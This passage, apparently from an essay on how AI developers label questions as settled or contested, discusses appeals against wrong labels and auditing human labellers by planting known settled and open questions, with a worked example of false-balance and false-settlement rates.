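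A strict version of the rule would also keep labels in place that were wrong from the start. Facebook's "debunked" verdict on the man-made theory of COVID-19, for example, would have stayed, because the company cited no new evidence when it dropped it. A fair appeals process would let people reopen a label either with new evidence or by showing that the original decision misread the evidence available at the time. Appeals would take staff time, so the developer could use a quick check for most of them and reserve expert panels for difficult cases, as Evans and colleagues suggest for judging AI statements.

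### Testing the people who assign labels

A developer can measure both mistakes by mixing questions already known to be settled or contested into the labellers' ordinary work. Companies that pay people to label data already plant questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but using them to check how labellers apply the "contested" label is a proposal.

Suppose an auditor plants 100 settled questions and 100 open ones. The labellers mark 6 of the settled questions as contested and 20 of the open ones as settled. The rate of false balance is 6% and the rate of false settlement is 20%. A developer who saw only the combined error rate of 13% would miss this difference and might tighten the wrong rule. The 6% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 100 settled questions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%.

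The auditor should include findings that are unwelcome to different political groups, such as that humans are warming the planet and that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The evidence supports both. If labellers called one settled and the other contested, their politics might be affecting their work, or they might know less about one subject. More questions on each subject would help the auditor distinguish between these explanations.

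The hardest part is finding suitable open questions. Labellers will recognise famous examples, and results on easy cases are a poor guide to performance on the close calls where most disputes occur. Auditors can also be wrong about which questions are settled, so outsiders should be able to examine their answer key after the test. An auditor who works for the developer may be reluctant to report bad results, which is a reason for someone outside the company to choose the questions and publish both error rates.
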